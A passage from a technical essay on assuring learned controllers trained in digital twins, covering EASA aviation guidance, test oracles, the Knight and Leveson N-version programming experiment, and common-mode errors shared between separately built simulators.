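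A separate team that tests a learned controller in the developer's simulator has managerial independence but not technical independence. A team that verifies hand-written software in the developer's simulator has the same problem, but it can also review the code against the requirements. A learned controller allows much less of this review, so sharing a simulator weakens its verification more.

### Requirements and traceability

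Reviewers can still check a learned controller's written limits for gaps and contradictions. But the reward and the twin also determine what the policy does, so reviewers need to treat both as requirements.

They can often check the reward with simple arithmetic. Suppose the reward deducts 1,000 points for a flood and adds 3 points a day for the electricity saved by keeping the sump nearly full. The saving adds up to about 1,100 points a year, so training will favour a policy that floods the town once a year over one that never floods and uses more electricity. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly asks applicants to explain how the function that training minimises relates to the performance they need.

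For the twin, the substitute is a written list of its assumptions and their sources. A reviewer who reads "valve delay: 1 second, default value" has a reason to time the valve. The list should also give the range over which someone has checked each value against the plant.

*Traceability* means linking each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and linking each piece of code back to a requirement. A trained controller's requirements can still be linked to tests, and EASA asks applicants in its concept paper to confirm that test cases cover every requirement. But no particular number inside a neural network corresponds to a requirement such as the limit of six starts an hour. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that engineers may be unable to describe such a system's behaviour fully by breaking requirements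 down into smaller ones.

One substitute is to trace the policy to its training. In its concept paper, EASA asks for a clear link from each data set to its original source, with every processing step reproducible. A twin generates its data during training, so the equivalent record would contain the twin's version and settings, the reward code, the training program and the random seeds. If somebody later finds a wrong pump flow in version 12 of the twin, the owner can use the record to identify every policy trained in that version, but the record doesn't show whether the twin's values are correct.

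Another substitute is the *operational domain*, a precise description of the conditions the controller should handle. A blog post on EASA's newest draft, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), reports that EASA calls this description a "proxy" for traceability. The engineer shows that an action occurred within the declared conditions, instead of showing which requirement led to it. For a twin-trained controller, the engineer needs to compare the description with the conditions in which somebody has checked the twin. If the policy lets the sump level rise above four metres and the plant has no records above that level, the comparison reveals the gap even if every simulated storm ends well.

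### Inspecting a policy

Most of the software around a policy is still written code that engineers can read, including the twin, the reward calculation, the training program and the program that runs the policy on the plant. A trained network may need converting before it can run on the plant's hardware. In its concept paper, EASA asks applicants to identify each conversion step and set tolerances for differences between the outputs of the original and converted networks. Ordinary software engineers can do all of these checks, which don't depend on the twin being correct.

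The network may contain many thousands of numbers, which nobody can review like code. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) explains why the obvious substitutes for such a review aren't enough for aviation. Statistical testing can't cover a large input space completely. Formal verification can cover every input in a region, but Reluplex, a well-known method, needs exponentially more computation as the network grows. In practice, this limits Reluplex to small networks or small regions. EASA's concept paper also describes formal methods as promising but limited to local checks, such as proving that a small error in one temperature reading can't move a valve by more than a set amount.

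Some policies are simple enough to inspect on a plot. Suppose the pump policy uses only the water level and its rate of rise. An engineer can calculate how many pumps the policy would run at every combination of 500 levels and 200 rates of rise, 100,000 in all, and plot the results on one page. The plot would show that the policy doesn't start all the pumps until the sump is more than four metres deep. Errors in the twin can't conceal this behaviour, because the check doesn't use the twin.

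The method quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. The six humidity readings in the earlier backdoor example have a trillion possible combinations. An owner who wants a policy that people can inspect therefore has a reason to give it few inputs, even if a policy with more inputs would save slightly more energy.

EASA also asks how much the trained model changes when engineers alter the training data slightly or start from different random values. If ten training runs produce ten very different pump rules, the reward and the twin leave much of the rule undetermined. If all ten match, the training is repeatable, but a wrong delay in the twin would affect all ten in the same way.

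### Test design and acceptance

An independent team can still design its own tests. In its concept paper, EASA recommends tests based on the requirements and tests with extreme cases, conditions outside the operational domain and deliberately hostile inputs. The team can choose all of these without asking the developers.

The hard part is finding a source of correct results, which engineers call a *test oracle*. For the limit on pump starts, the requirement itself is the oracle, because a tester can count the starts against the limit of six. The decision to start a third pump at 3.2 metres may have no agreed right answer, so the tester has to look at what happens afterwards. In a simulated test, the twin calculates what happens, so the twin becomes the oracle.

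The checkers can partly replace the twin with a spreadsheet model and site measurements, and they can ask experienced operators to judge the policy's decisions. For air traffic control, Pepper and colleagues argue that automated tests alone are insufficient because they can't capture the situational judgement of trained human controllers. But a human assessor watching simulated traffic is judging the agent's decisions, and probably won't notice if a simulated aircraft descends slightly too fast.

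At acceptance, an independent person can still apply pass marks that the owner fixed in advance. When engineers fix a bug in written software after a failed test, they rightly run that test again. But if they retrain a policy until it passes the same test, they may just be selecting a policy that suits that test. If 20 unsuitable policies each have an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. EASA warns in the concept paper that going back to change the data or training may invalidate the test set, in which case applicants need a new one.

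New scenarios remove this selection effect, but they don't show that the simulator is accurate. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) treats these issues separately. It studies how to approve a landing controller after a limited number of simulated flights with random changes in altitude, speed, pitch and sensor noise. The paper uses a simplified two-dimensional landing model, which it describes as a controlled testbed, not a certified aircraft simulator. Approving a controller for real flight would require separate evidence that the simulator is accurate.

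Acceptance also has to apply to one fixed policy. Under Issue 02, EASA won't accept a system that keeps learning in operation. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case study, the agent trains in the UK airspace twin, and the developers then freeze its policy before applying it to live traffic data. If they retrain the agent, the old acceptance result no longer applies.

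### Separate data or a separate simulator

Current aviation guidance is clearer about separate data than about separate simulators. For safety-related applications, EASA's concept paper says the test data should share no data points with the training data or with the validation data engineers use to choose between models. Ideally, the test data should come from real operation, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as at or beyond the limits of flight.

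A twin's owner could satisfy the first condition by running new storms in the same twin, because the training and test sets would share no storms. This wouldn't satisfy the preference for real data. EASA allows one exception, which is that *surrogate models* (fast approximations of slower models) may be tested entirely on data from a high-fidelity model. This makes sense when the surrogate is meant to reproduce the slower model, because the slower model's outputs are then correct by definition. A pump controller has to control the real station, so agreement with the twin is not enough.

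In the concept paper, EASA also asks applicants to document how much they rely on the training environment and to qualify it accordingly. EASA describes this environment as hardware and software, and the guidance doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether EASA meant to include a simulator's physics. A cautious applicant would include the physics. Even if it is included, these provisions require separate data and a qualified training environment, but not a second simulator.

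EASA's request for a *generalisation bound* shows how data rules can miss a simulator's errors. Such a bound limits the gap between a model's error in development and its expected error in operation. One standard form in the concept paper is

gap < √[ (d · ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N ]

N is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the family of models, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With a million examples, a complexity of 10,000 and a δ of 5%, the gap could be as large as 23 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 percentage point would take more than a billion examples. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and notes that applicants can get bounds from a large test set instead.

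The formula assumes that the examples come from the conditions the controller will meet in operation. A fast simulator can supply a billion examples, which makes the bound look achievable, but if those examples come from the twin, the bound leaves out model error.

EASA's guidance is still changing. Proposed Issue 03, released in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and more highly automated systems (EASA, 2026). The consultation closed on 12 August, so applicants don't yet have a final version. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this rulemaking on Issue 02, which doesn't cover reinforcement learning. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) lists supervised and unsupervised learning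 among the methods the proposal covers. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

In its conference paper, EASA suggests that an AI-based tool in an aviation organisation may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output without such verification, EASA suggests qualifying the tool to a level that matches the risk. A trained policy is, in effect, an output of the twin and the training program. If the acceptance test runs in the same twin, the verification isn't independent, so the owner shouldn't use the test as a reason to skip qualifying the twin.

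The standards organisations SAE International and EUROCAE are still developing a joint standard for airborne AI, according to Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) in *GURU*. They also summarise the NRC's 2024 assessment of gaps in its framework for AI. By their account, the NRC expects physics-based models in safety-significant roles and lists the lack of a test oracle among the problems with AI. Such an expectation concerns the type of model and doesn't require more than one, so a twin based on sound physical equations could meet it and still contain the wrong delay for one valve.

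Grosvenor and colleagues work for a company developing a system that uses a validated model for the final decision on safety, so they have an interest in reading the guidance as support for that design. They acknowledge, however, that the documents differ in status and don't form a single certification scheme.

### How the airspace twin's builders assured it

The builders of the UK airspace twin had no suitable standard to follow. Pepper and colleagues write that there is no comprehensive framework for assuring digital twins in air traffic management. Regulators have published general principles on machine learning, but no detailed standard for machine-learned models or twins in this field. Pepper and colleagues also say it is unclear whether engineers should assure a twin and an AI agent separately or together, because the two could behave unexpectedly when they interact.

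They therefore built an *assurance case*, a structured argument that divides a broad claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) presents the full case, which covers the flow of data into the twin, its representation of those data, its predictions of aircraft movements, and its connection to AI agents.

Much of the evidence comes from real flights. Using a week of traffic from July 2019, the researchers started the twin from recorded aircraft positions, gave the simulated aircraft the instructions that human controllers had actually issued, and compared the predicted movements with what happened. For descending Boeing 737-800s, they also ran BADA, a standard aircraft performance model:

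| Average error for descending Boeing 737-800s | Airspace twin | BADA |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed (knots) | 16.8 | 23.0 |
| Rate of descent (feet per minute) | 566 | 1,009 |

The twin is clearly better than BADA here, but its remaining errors matter. If a descent rate stayed wrong by 566 feet per minute, the predicted height would be more than 1,000 feet off after two minutes. Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft 1,000 feet apart vertically if they are not far enough apart horizontally.

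For training and testing agents, the twin can generate a range of plausible movements instead of a single prediction. Pepper and colleagues checked whether this range is realistic by comparing simulated descents with real ones that they had not used to build the model. The share of aircraft that had finished descending by a given time differed by up to about 16 percentage points between the twin and the records. On another measure, the simulated descent times would have to shift by an average of 32 seconds to match the real ones. The researchers admit that such measures are difficult to interpret, but expect them to be useful for showing compliance if regulators set thresholds.

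They used a different comparison for the human trainees' course. For each of 31 exercises, they had logs of 32 runs in NATS's training simulator. They replayed the trainees' instructions in the twin and measured how far the aircraft ended up from their logged positions. Instructors suggested limits of 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally, and the average errors in every exercise were well below both. This shows that the twin reproduces the exam, but it isn't independent evidence about real aircraft, because the developers had tuned this part of the twin to match the training simulator.

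Humans issued the instructions in both sets of tests. A learned agent might combine turns and descents in ways that human controllers rarely do, and the twin's measured error wouldn't necessarily apply to those combinations. This is a practical reason to assure the agent and the twin together. After training, engineers could list the instructions the agent gives most often, find similar ones in the flight records, and measure the twin's error on those flights. If they found too few matches for an instruction, they would know that the parts of the test that relied on it had little support from real data.

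Pepper and colleagues don't claim to have done this. They present their assurance case, which covers only the twin, as a first step towards later work on how the twin interacts with agents. According to the fuller account of the case, an agent and the twin may each need their own case if they operate as a single system. Separate cases could still leave a gap if the twin's case considers only human instructions and the agent's case relies on it to show that the twin is accurate enough.

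### One good twin or two weak ones

The airspace project also supports an argument against requiring a second simulator. The researchers had a large record of real flights and used it to test one detailed model. A second team with a smaller budget might have built a model with BADA's larger errors. If the two models then disagreed about a descending aircraft, the disagreement would probably be due more to the second model's errors than to a fault in the agent.

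A weak second twin can also do harm. It will reject some sound controllers, and after investigating several false alarms, engineers will be tempted to dismiss the next rejection. They might also adjust the second twin until it agrees with the first, which would remove the difference that made it useful. Money spent on site measurements doesn't have this drawback, because engineers can use what they measure, such as a valve delay, to correct the original twin.

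Suppose an owner can afford either one good twin with a 2% chance of containing a dangerous undetected error or two cheaper twins with a 10% chance each. With the good twin in both roles, the chance of a false acceptance from this cause is 2%. With the cheaper pair, the owner trains in one and tests in the other. A false acceptance then requires an error in the training twin and a failure of the test twin to reveal it:

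| Chance that the test twin misses the training twin's error | False acceptance with two cheaper twins |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 2% |
| 30% | 3% |

The owner should prefer the pair only if the second twin misses fewer than one in five of the first twin's dangerous errors. These percentages are invented, but the comparison illustrates the disagreement. Those who favor one good twin can point to the extra errors in cheap models, while supporters of a second twin need evidence that it will usually be right where the first is wrong.

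The choice is less stark if the two simulators do different jobs. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) notes that training can take thousands to millions of simulations, so the simulator must be simple enough to run quickly. How realistic it needs to be is an open research question. Some engineers begin training on a simple model and finish on a more detailed one.

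An acceptance test needs far fewer runs than training. If training takes a million simulated storms and the test takes a thousand, the test simulator can be a thousand times slower for the same total computing time. An owner might therefore train the controller on a fast, approximate model and spend more of the budget on a detailed one for testing. The detailed model would still need checking against the plant, including any values its builders copied from the fast one.

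## Why separately built models can still share their errors

An owner who pays for a second twin hopes it will be right where the first is wrong. Suppose 5% of twins contain a dangerous flaw. If the flaws in two separately built twins are *independent*, a flaw in the first doesn't change the chance of one in the second, so both will be flawed in only 5% of 5% of cases, or 0.25%. Software engineers used to make the same calculation about programs, until an experiment in the 1980s tested it.

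The programs came from *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and a majority vote decides the output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978 and says that it mostly stayed within safety-critical work, with cost a major issue. The Airbus A310, for example, had two separate programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Some advocates also proposed testing a program by running it and a second version on many cases and treating an output as correct whenever the two agreed. A *cross-simulator test* of a learned controller, in which engineers run the finished policy in a simulator that it wasn't trained in, relies on similar reasoning.

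### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students write 27 versions of the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine. The program was part of an imaginary anti-missile system. It read a set of radar points, checked fifteen conditions (such as whether the points fitted inside a circle of a given size), and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

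The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered the same faults out of all of them. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests. A version failed a test if any of its 241 outputs was wrong.

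Most of the programs Knight and Leveson tested were very reliable. Six never failed in a million tests, and the worst failed 9,656 times, just under 1%. Given their individual failure rates, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 tests if their failures had been independent. They did so on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight versions failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but the evidence was much stronger than that, since the count was about 100 standard deviations above the expected value.

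The averages hide large differences between pairs of versions:

| Virginia version | Irvine version | Tests both failed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 8 (323 failures) | No. 20 (936 failures) | 323 | 0.3 |
| No. 8 (323 failures) | No. 22 (9,656 failures) | 36 | 3 |
| No. 6 (1,149 failures) | No. 22 (9,656 failures) | 15 | 11 |

Version 20 failed all 323 tests that version 8 failed, although their programmers were 3,000 miles apart. An engineer who used version 20 to check version 8 would have had no correct answer to compare with on any of those tests. Version 22 was the least reliable of all 27 versions, but it was right on 287 of them. It would therefore have been a much better checker, although it would have raised more than 9,600 false alarms, compared with about 600 for version 20. An owner choosing a second twin has a similar problem, because a twin's overall accuracy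 doesn't show whether it is accurate where the first twin is wrong.

Some of the shared faults were ordinary misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make it give the wrong answer in borderline cases. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking if the angle between them was zero, forgetting that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame either mistake on the specification.

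*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) later examined the faults in more detail and showed that versions could fail on the same input because of faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. Two digital twins can also fail on the same case because of different errors. In the tank example, suppose a second team remembers the slow valve but sets the delay to 2 seconds instead of the real 2.5. Their error is different from the first team's and much smaller, but the unsafe controller still passes in their twin.

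### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, objected to the experiment, as did three of his former students. They argued that the programming had been casual, the acceptance tests too small and the program too short. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous version of his method would have removed most of the faults before acceptance.

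In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson wrote that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA studies that published failure rates. A later UCLA study had reported few identical faults, but they found no sign that anyone had tested whether its versions failed independently. They also wrote that the later study's 64-page specification had fixed so much of the design that the versions had little room to differ.

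Knight and Leveson's best evidence came from another experiment, in which a group led by Dave Eckhardt of NASA collected the same kind of data on 20 programs from four universities. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports the results. According to Knight and Leveson, the group used a development method close to the one in the later UCLA study and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to the group.

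Another objection was that Knight and Leveson had counted versions as failing together even when they gave different wrong answers, which a vote wouldn't mistake for a correct one. They replied that a system that must act has still failed if it produces no usable answer. The objection is partly valid for twins. Two twins that are wrong in different ways may predict different water levels, and an engineer who compares the levels will notice the difference. But if the engineer checks only whether the controller passed, the twins will seem to agree.

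Knight and Leveson's programs were between 327 and 1,004 lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem and didn't claim that separate versions were useless. On average, three versions with a majority vote failed on about 40 tests in a million, compared with 700 for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the three-version figure would have been about one in a million.

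In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out that some of the three-version systems were still considerably less reliable than some single versions. They also report that Airbus used separately written software in several of its aircraft, while Boeing decided against it for the 777. Keeping the versions separate would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. The owner of a pump station faces a similar choice, since a second modelling team that never talks to the operators is less likely to copy the first team's mistakes but more likely to misunderstand the plant.

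### Why separate teams fail together

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained that software versions can fail together, even when the teams that wrote them had no contact, because some inputs are harder than others.

Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for one specification. Let t(x) be the share of them that fail on input x, which is also the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on it. If two teams work separately, the chance that both their versions fail on that particular input is t(x) × t(x). In operation, the input X is random, so the overall chance is the average of t² over all the inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. The average of a square always equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

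P(both fail) = E[t(X)²] = (E[t(X)])² + Var[t(X)]

Here E is the average over inputs and Var is the variance of the difficulty across inputs. The first term on the right is the value we would get if the errors were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose 99% of the inputs are easy, with t = 0.001, and 1% are hard, with t = 0.5:

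| Inputs | Share | t | Contribution to average failure rate | Contribution to joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99% | 0.001 | 0.00099 | 0.000001 |
| Hard | 1% | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.00599 | 0.0025 |

If the two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be the square of the average failure rate, or 0.000036. The probability is 0.0025, about 70 times as high. Each version fails on only 0.6% of inputs overall, but if one has just failed, the chance that the other fails too is 0.0025 / 0.00599, or 42%, because the first failure is evidence that the input is one of the hard ones.

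Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how much a majority vote helps when some inputs are harder for all the programs. They assumed an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000 and a small share of harder inputs, on which up to 10% of programs fail. Under these assumptions, a majority vote of five programs fails about 100 times less often than a single program. If the programs failed independently, it would fail more than 100,000 times less often. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion would take 17 programs, instead of the five that would be enough if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee chose these difficulties as an illustration, since nobody had measured them.

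If more than half of all teams would build a model that gets a particular input wrong, adding models to a majority vote makes the vote more likely to be wrong on that input. The same may have applied to Schiaparelli's parachute. If most teams at the time would have left area oscillation out of their models, a vote among ten simulators would only have made the engineers more confident in the wrong answer.

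### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. Programs written by method A have difficulty t_A(x), and programs written by method B have difficulty t_B(x). The chance that one of each fails together is

P(both fail) = E[t_A(X)] × E[t_B(X)] + Cov[t_A(X), t_B(X)]

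The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, both methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

In the earlier example, suppose method A is weak on 1% of the inputs and method B on a different 1%. Each has a failure chance of 0.5 on its own hard inputs and 0.001 on the rest. Each method's average failure rate is still 0.00599, but the chance that both fail together falls from 0.0025 to about 0.000011, less than a third of what independence predicts.

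Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. Calculations from Knight and Leveson's data gave a positive one. A different experiment with artificial errors gave a negative one, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. Even with a positive covariance, they expect two different methods to do better than one method used twice if the individual programs are equally reliable. A weak method can lose this advantage because its programs may fail so often that they also fail on the inputs that are hard for the other method.

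### From programs to twins

For a pump station, x is an operating condition, such as a storm with more than four metres of water in the sump, and t(x) is the chance that a competent modelling team gets that condition dangerously wrong. Conditions with plenty of records are probably easy to model, because calibration corrects the mistakes. Deep water is hard for every team to model if the plant has no records of it, especially if the teams all take the pump's behaviour from the same manufacturer's data sheet.

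Learned controllers may make this worse. Knight and Leveson's inputs came from a random generator, but a policy's actions partly determine its operating conditions, and training favours conditions that look better in the training twin than they are in the real plant. In the numerical example, if a policy spends 10% of its time in the hard conditions instead of 1%, the chance that both twins are wrong about the current condition rises from 0.25% to 2.5%. To avoid sharing these errors, a second team would have had to model the plant's unusual conditions particularly well, without knowing which ones the policy would lead to.

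If 5% of training twins have a dangerous flaw, the chance of a false acceptance depends on how often the test twin repeats it:

| Acceptance test | Chance that the test repeats the flaw | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| In the training twin | 100% | 5% |
| In a second twin with closely related errors | 40% | 2% |
| In a second twin with independent errors | 5% | 0.25% |

The table assumes that every flawed training twin produces an unsafe controller and that the test includes the conditions in which the flaw matters. "Repeats the flaw" means the second twin also passes the unsafe controller, even if the two twins have different errors, as with the 2-second delay.

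A second twin with a 40% chance of repeating the first twin's flaw still prevents 60% of false acceptances. But an owner who assumed the twins' errors were independent would expect it to prevent 95%, and would underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of eight. The chance of repetition also affects the earlier choice between one good twin and two cheaper ones, each with a 10% chance of a dangerous error. If the chance of repetition is 40%, the cheaper pair has a false acceptance rate of 4%, twice that of the good twin.

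### The beta factor

Reliability engineers use a similar conditional probability for backup equipment. The *beta factor* is the chance that when one unit fails, the others have also failed from a common cause. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites a 1981 hardware report with some data for values between 0.07 and 0.4. If a system needs two of its three units to work and may fail at most once in 1,000 demands, each unit could fail on up to 1.8% of demands if failures were independent. With realistic common-mode failures, each unit's limit is about 0.5%.

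The 40% in the table for twins is at the top of this range. β excludes failures that coincide by chance, so a β of 0.4 combined with a 5% flaw rate would give a total repetition rate of about 43%. In the example with easy and hard inputs, the total was 42%, almost all of it from the hard inputs. These comparisons give an idea of scale, but values measured on pumps and switches aren't estimates for simulation models.

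A single value of β may also be misleading, because it implies that shared failures become rarer in proportion to other failures. Littlewood doubts this. Making each unit more reliable may mostly remove its individual faults and leave the common ones, which would raise β. Knight and Leveson suspected something similar in software, since compilers and tests probably catch one programmer's slips more easily than misconceptions that many programmers share.

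Calibrating both twins against the same plant records could reduce the flaws in each twin much more than it reduces false acceptance. Suppose calibration cuts the share of twins with a dangerous flaw from 5% to 2%. The remaining flaws are in conditions the records do not cover, where both teams had to rely on the same assumptions, so the chance that a flaw in one twin also appears in the other rises from 40% to 80%. False acceptance then falls only from 2% (5% × 40%) to 1.6% (2% × 80%).

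These numbers are invented, because measuring the real ones is difficult. To estimate t(x) directly, researchers would need many separately built twins of one plant and the correct result for each condition. An owner could instead test one particular pair of safeguards, but Littlewood and colleagues calculate that showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. A pump station won't see that many severe storms. Butler and Finelli conclude more generally, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. Owners should therefore treat any claimed repetition rate as an assumption, and check whether their decision would change if the rate were 40% instead of 5%.

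### Seismic and climate models

Scientific software is closer to a digital twin than a missile-launch exercise is. *How Accurate Is Scientific Software?* (Hatton and Roberts, 1994) compared nine commercial packages that oil companies and others use to turn seismic recordings into pictures of underground rock. Different organisations had written the packages, all in Fortran, from the same or similar published mathematics. The researchers gave all nine the same data and settings.

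Hatton and Roberts compared nine packages and found that the results drifted apart by about 1% for every 4,000 lines of code. The differences were not random. They reported obvious flaws to the developers to reduce the disagreement. The comparison exposed mistakes that the developers' own testing had missed, which supports using a second simulator, but it couldn't reveal an error that all nine packages shared. The results also suggest that two large twins will often disagree because of coding faults unrelated to the controller, and somebody will have to investigate each difference.

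Climate models built by separate institutions can share many of their errors. *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2011) compared the errors of 24 leading models in reproducing twentieth-century climate, and estimated that together they held only as much information as about eight independent models. Some of the models came from the same research centre or shared code, but this didn't explain all of the similarity, since models from different centres also tended to be wrong in similar ways.

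If two firms build pump-station twins in the same commercial simulation package, an error in the package's pump equations would affect both twins, even if the firms never exchange a file. Climate centres that share code are in a similar position. If the firms used different packages, they would no longer have this code in common, but both packages might still rely on the same textbook formula.

### Twins written by language models

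Language models have made it much cheaper to write a second simulator, which weakens the objection that most owners can't afford one. Shape of Code reports that people have started experimenting with generating many versions of a program from one specification. An owner could ask models from two different companies to write the training twin and the test twin, but the twins may be less independent than the owner would expect from using two companies.

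*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to make more similar mistakes. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

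The questions were mostly multiple-choice, and two models can pick the same wrong option by chance, so the 60% isn't an estimate of how often two generated twins would repeat a flaw. It is still a good reason not to assume that their errors are independent. Both models have probably learned from many of the same textbooks and public programs, and if the owner gives them the same written description with a valve delay of 1 second, both will use 1 second.

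Language models can write many programs quickly, which makes it easier to estimate Eckhardt and Lee's t(x), the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x. An engineer could have one language model write 200 pump-station simulators, run them all on recorded storms and count how many get each storm wrong. If 120 of them underestimate the water level in the same storm, another simulator from that model would probably do so too. The engineer could repeat the count with a second language model to see whether its simulators fail on the same storms. For a storm more severe than any on record, though, there would be no measured water level to compare the simulators with.

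## Which kinds of model diversity expose which errors

Two digital twins of the same plant can differ in anything from a random seed to the measurements their builders used. An owner choosing a test twin needs to know what it shares with the training twin, because the test can't expose errors in the shared parts.

### Seven ways to vary the model

New seeds and scenarios change the least. The program, equations and plant data stay the same, so the twin's errors do too.

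Engineers can also vary, during the test, the twin's parameters, such as friction, pump flows and delays. This exposes a wrong value if the range includes the true one. In the altered pump-station twin, the pumps deliver 700 litres a second above four metres instead of the real 500. If engineers vary the flow by 10%, the pumps always deliver at least 630 litres a second and keep up with the 600-litre storm. If they vary it by 20%, the flow can fall to 560 litres a second, and some runs may end in a flood.

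Another version of the same program, such as last year's release, exposes errors that only one of the versions contains. Engineers will probably load the same settings file into both, so an error in that file, such as a wrong pipe length, will appear in both. Changing versions is also a weak defence against sabotage, since fast16's developers kept adapting their malware to new builds of the programs they targeted.

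A *solver* is the part of a simulator that advances the equations through time. A *physics engine* is a package that also computes how solid bodies touch, slide and collide. Replacing either can expose numerical errors. For example, a solver that takes long time steps can smooth away a pressure surge that would burst a real pipe.

Having a second programmer reimplement the twin from the same equations and plant data can expose slips such as a wrong sign or litres entered as cubic metres, as well as changes an attacker hid in the original code. But if the attacker altered the equations or data, both programmers will copy the change.

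Another team can choose its own equations and may include a process that the first team left out, as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory did with its more detailed model of Schiaparelli's parachute. The two teams may still take their numbers from the same manufacturer.

The test twin can also use different source data, such as pump flows measured on site instead of the data sheet's values. These measurements can expose wrong values even if the rest of the twin stays the same.

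| What differs | What stays shared | Model errors it can expose | Does it catch biased physics planted in the training twin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds and scenarios | Program, equations, plant data | None | No |
| Parameter values | Program, equations, every value nobody varies | Wrong values, if the range includes the true one | Only if the range reaches the true value |
| Program version | Plant data, most code and equations | Errors in only one of the versions | Only if the other version lacks the change |
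| Solver or physics engine | Plant data, most equations | Numerical errors, poor handling of contact and friction | Only if the change is in the solver or engine |
| Implementation | Written equations, plant data | Coding errors, wrong units, wrong starting conditions | Yes, if the attacker changed only the code |
| Equations and team | Plant data, common textbooks | Missing or mistaken physics, coding errors | Usually, unless the change is in the shared data |
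| Source data | Equations, if the twin keeps them | Wrong plant values | Yes, if the new measurements cover the falsified value |

These differences are ordered only roughly from weakest to strongest, because new equations can't correct a wrong data sheet and a new pump measurement won't correct a coding error elsewhere. An owner who can afford to change both the equations and the data should do so. None of these differences exposes a backdoor in ordinary scenarios.

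### The tank with three causes for the wrong delay

The tank controller works with the twin's delay of 1 second but becomes unstable above about 2.1 seconds, and the real delay is 2.5 seconds. Whether a test twin exposes the error depends on why the twin's delay is wrong. Somebody may have typed 1 second into the twin although the data sheet correctly gave 2.5. The data sheet may be wrong and say 1 second. Or the twin's builders may have entered the correct sensor delay of 1 second but left out the valve, which adds another 1.5 seconds.

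The entries below show whether the bad controller passes in each test twin:

| Test twin | Typing error | Wrong data sheet | Valve left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds and scenarios | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Delay varied from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Older version, same settings file | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Another solver, same settings file | Passes | Passes | Passes |
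| New program from the same equations and data sheet | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| New equations, same data sheet | Fails | Passes | Fails if the new team includes the valve |
| Delay measured on the real tank | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If the data sheet is wrong, an owner could hire a second firm to build a new twin from scratch and still approve the bad controller, because both firms looked up the same number. Measuring the delay on the tank exposes the problem in all three cases. Entering a delay of 2.5 seconds in the original twin makes the simulated level unstable, so the owner doesn't need a second twin to see the problem.

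Varying the delay more widely would also work. With delays spread evenly from 0.5 to 3 seconds, about 35% of the test runs would be unstable.

### One set of vehicle models in seven flight simulators

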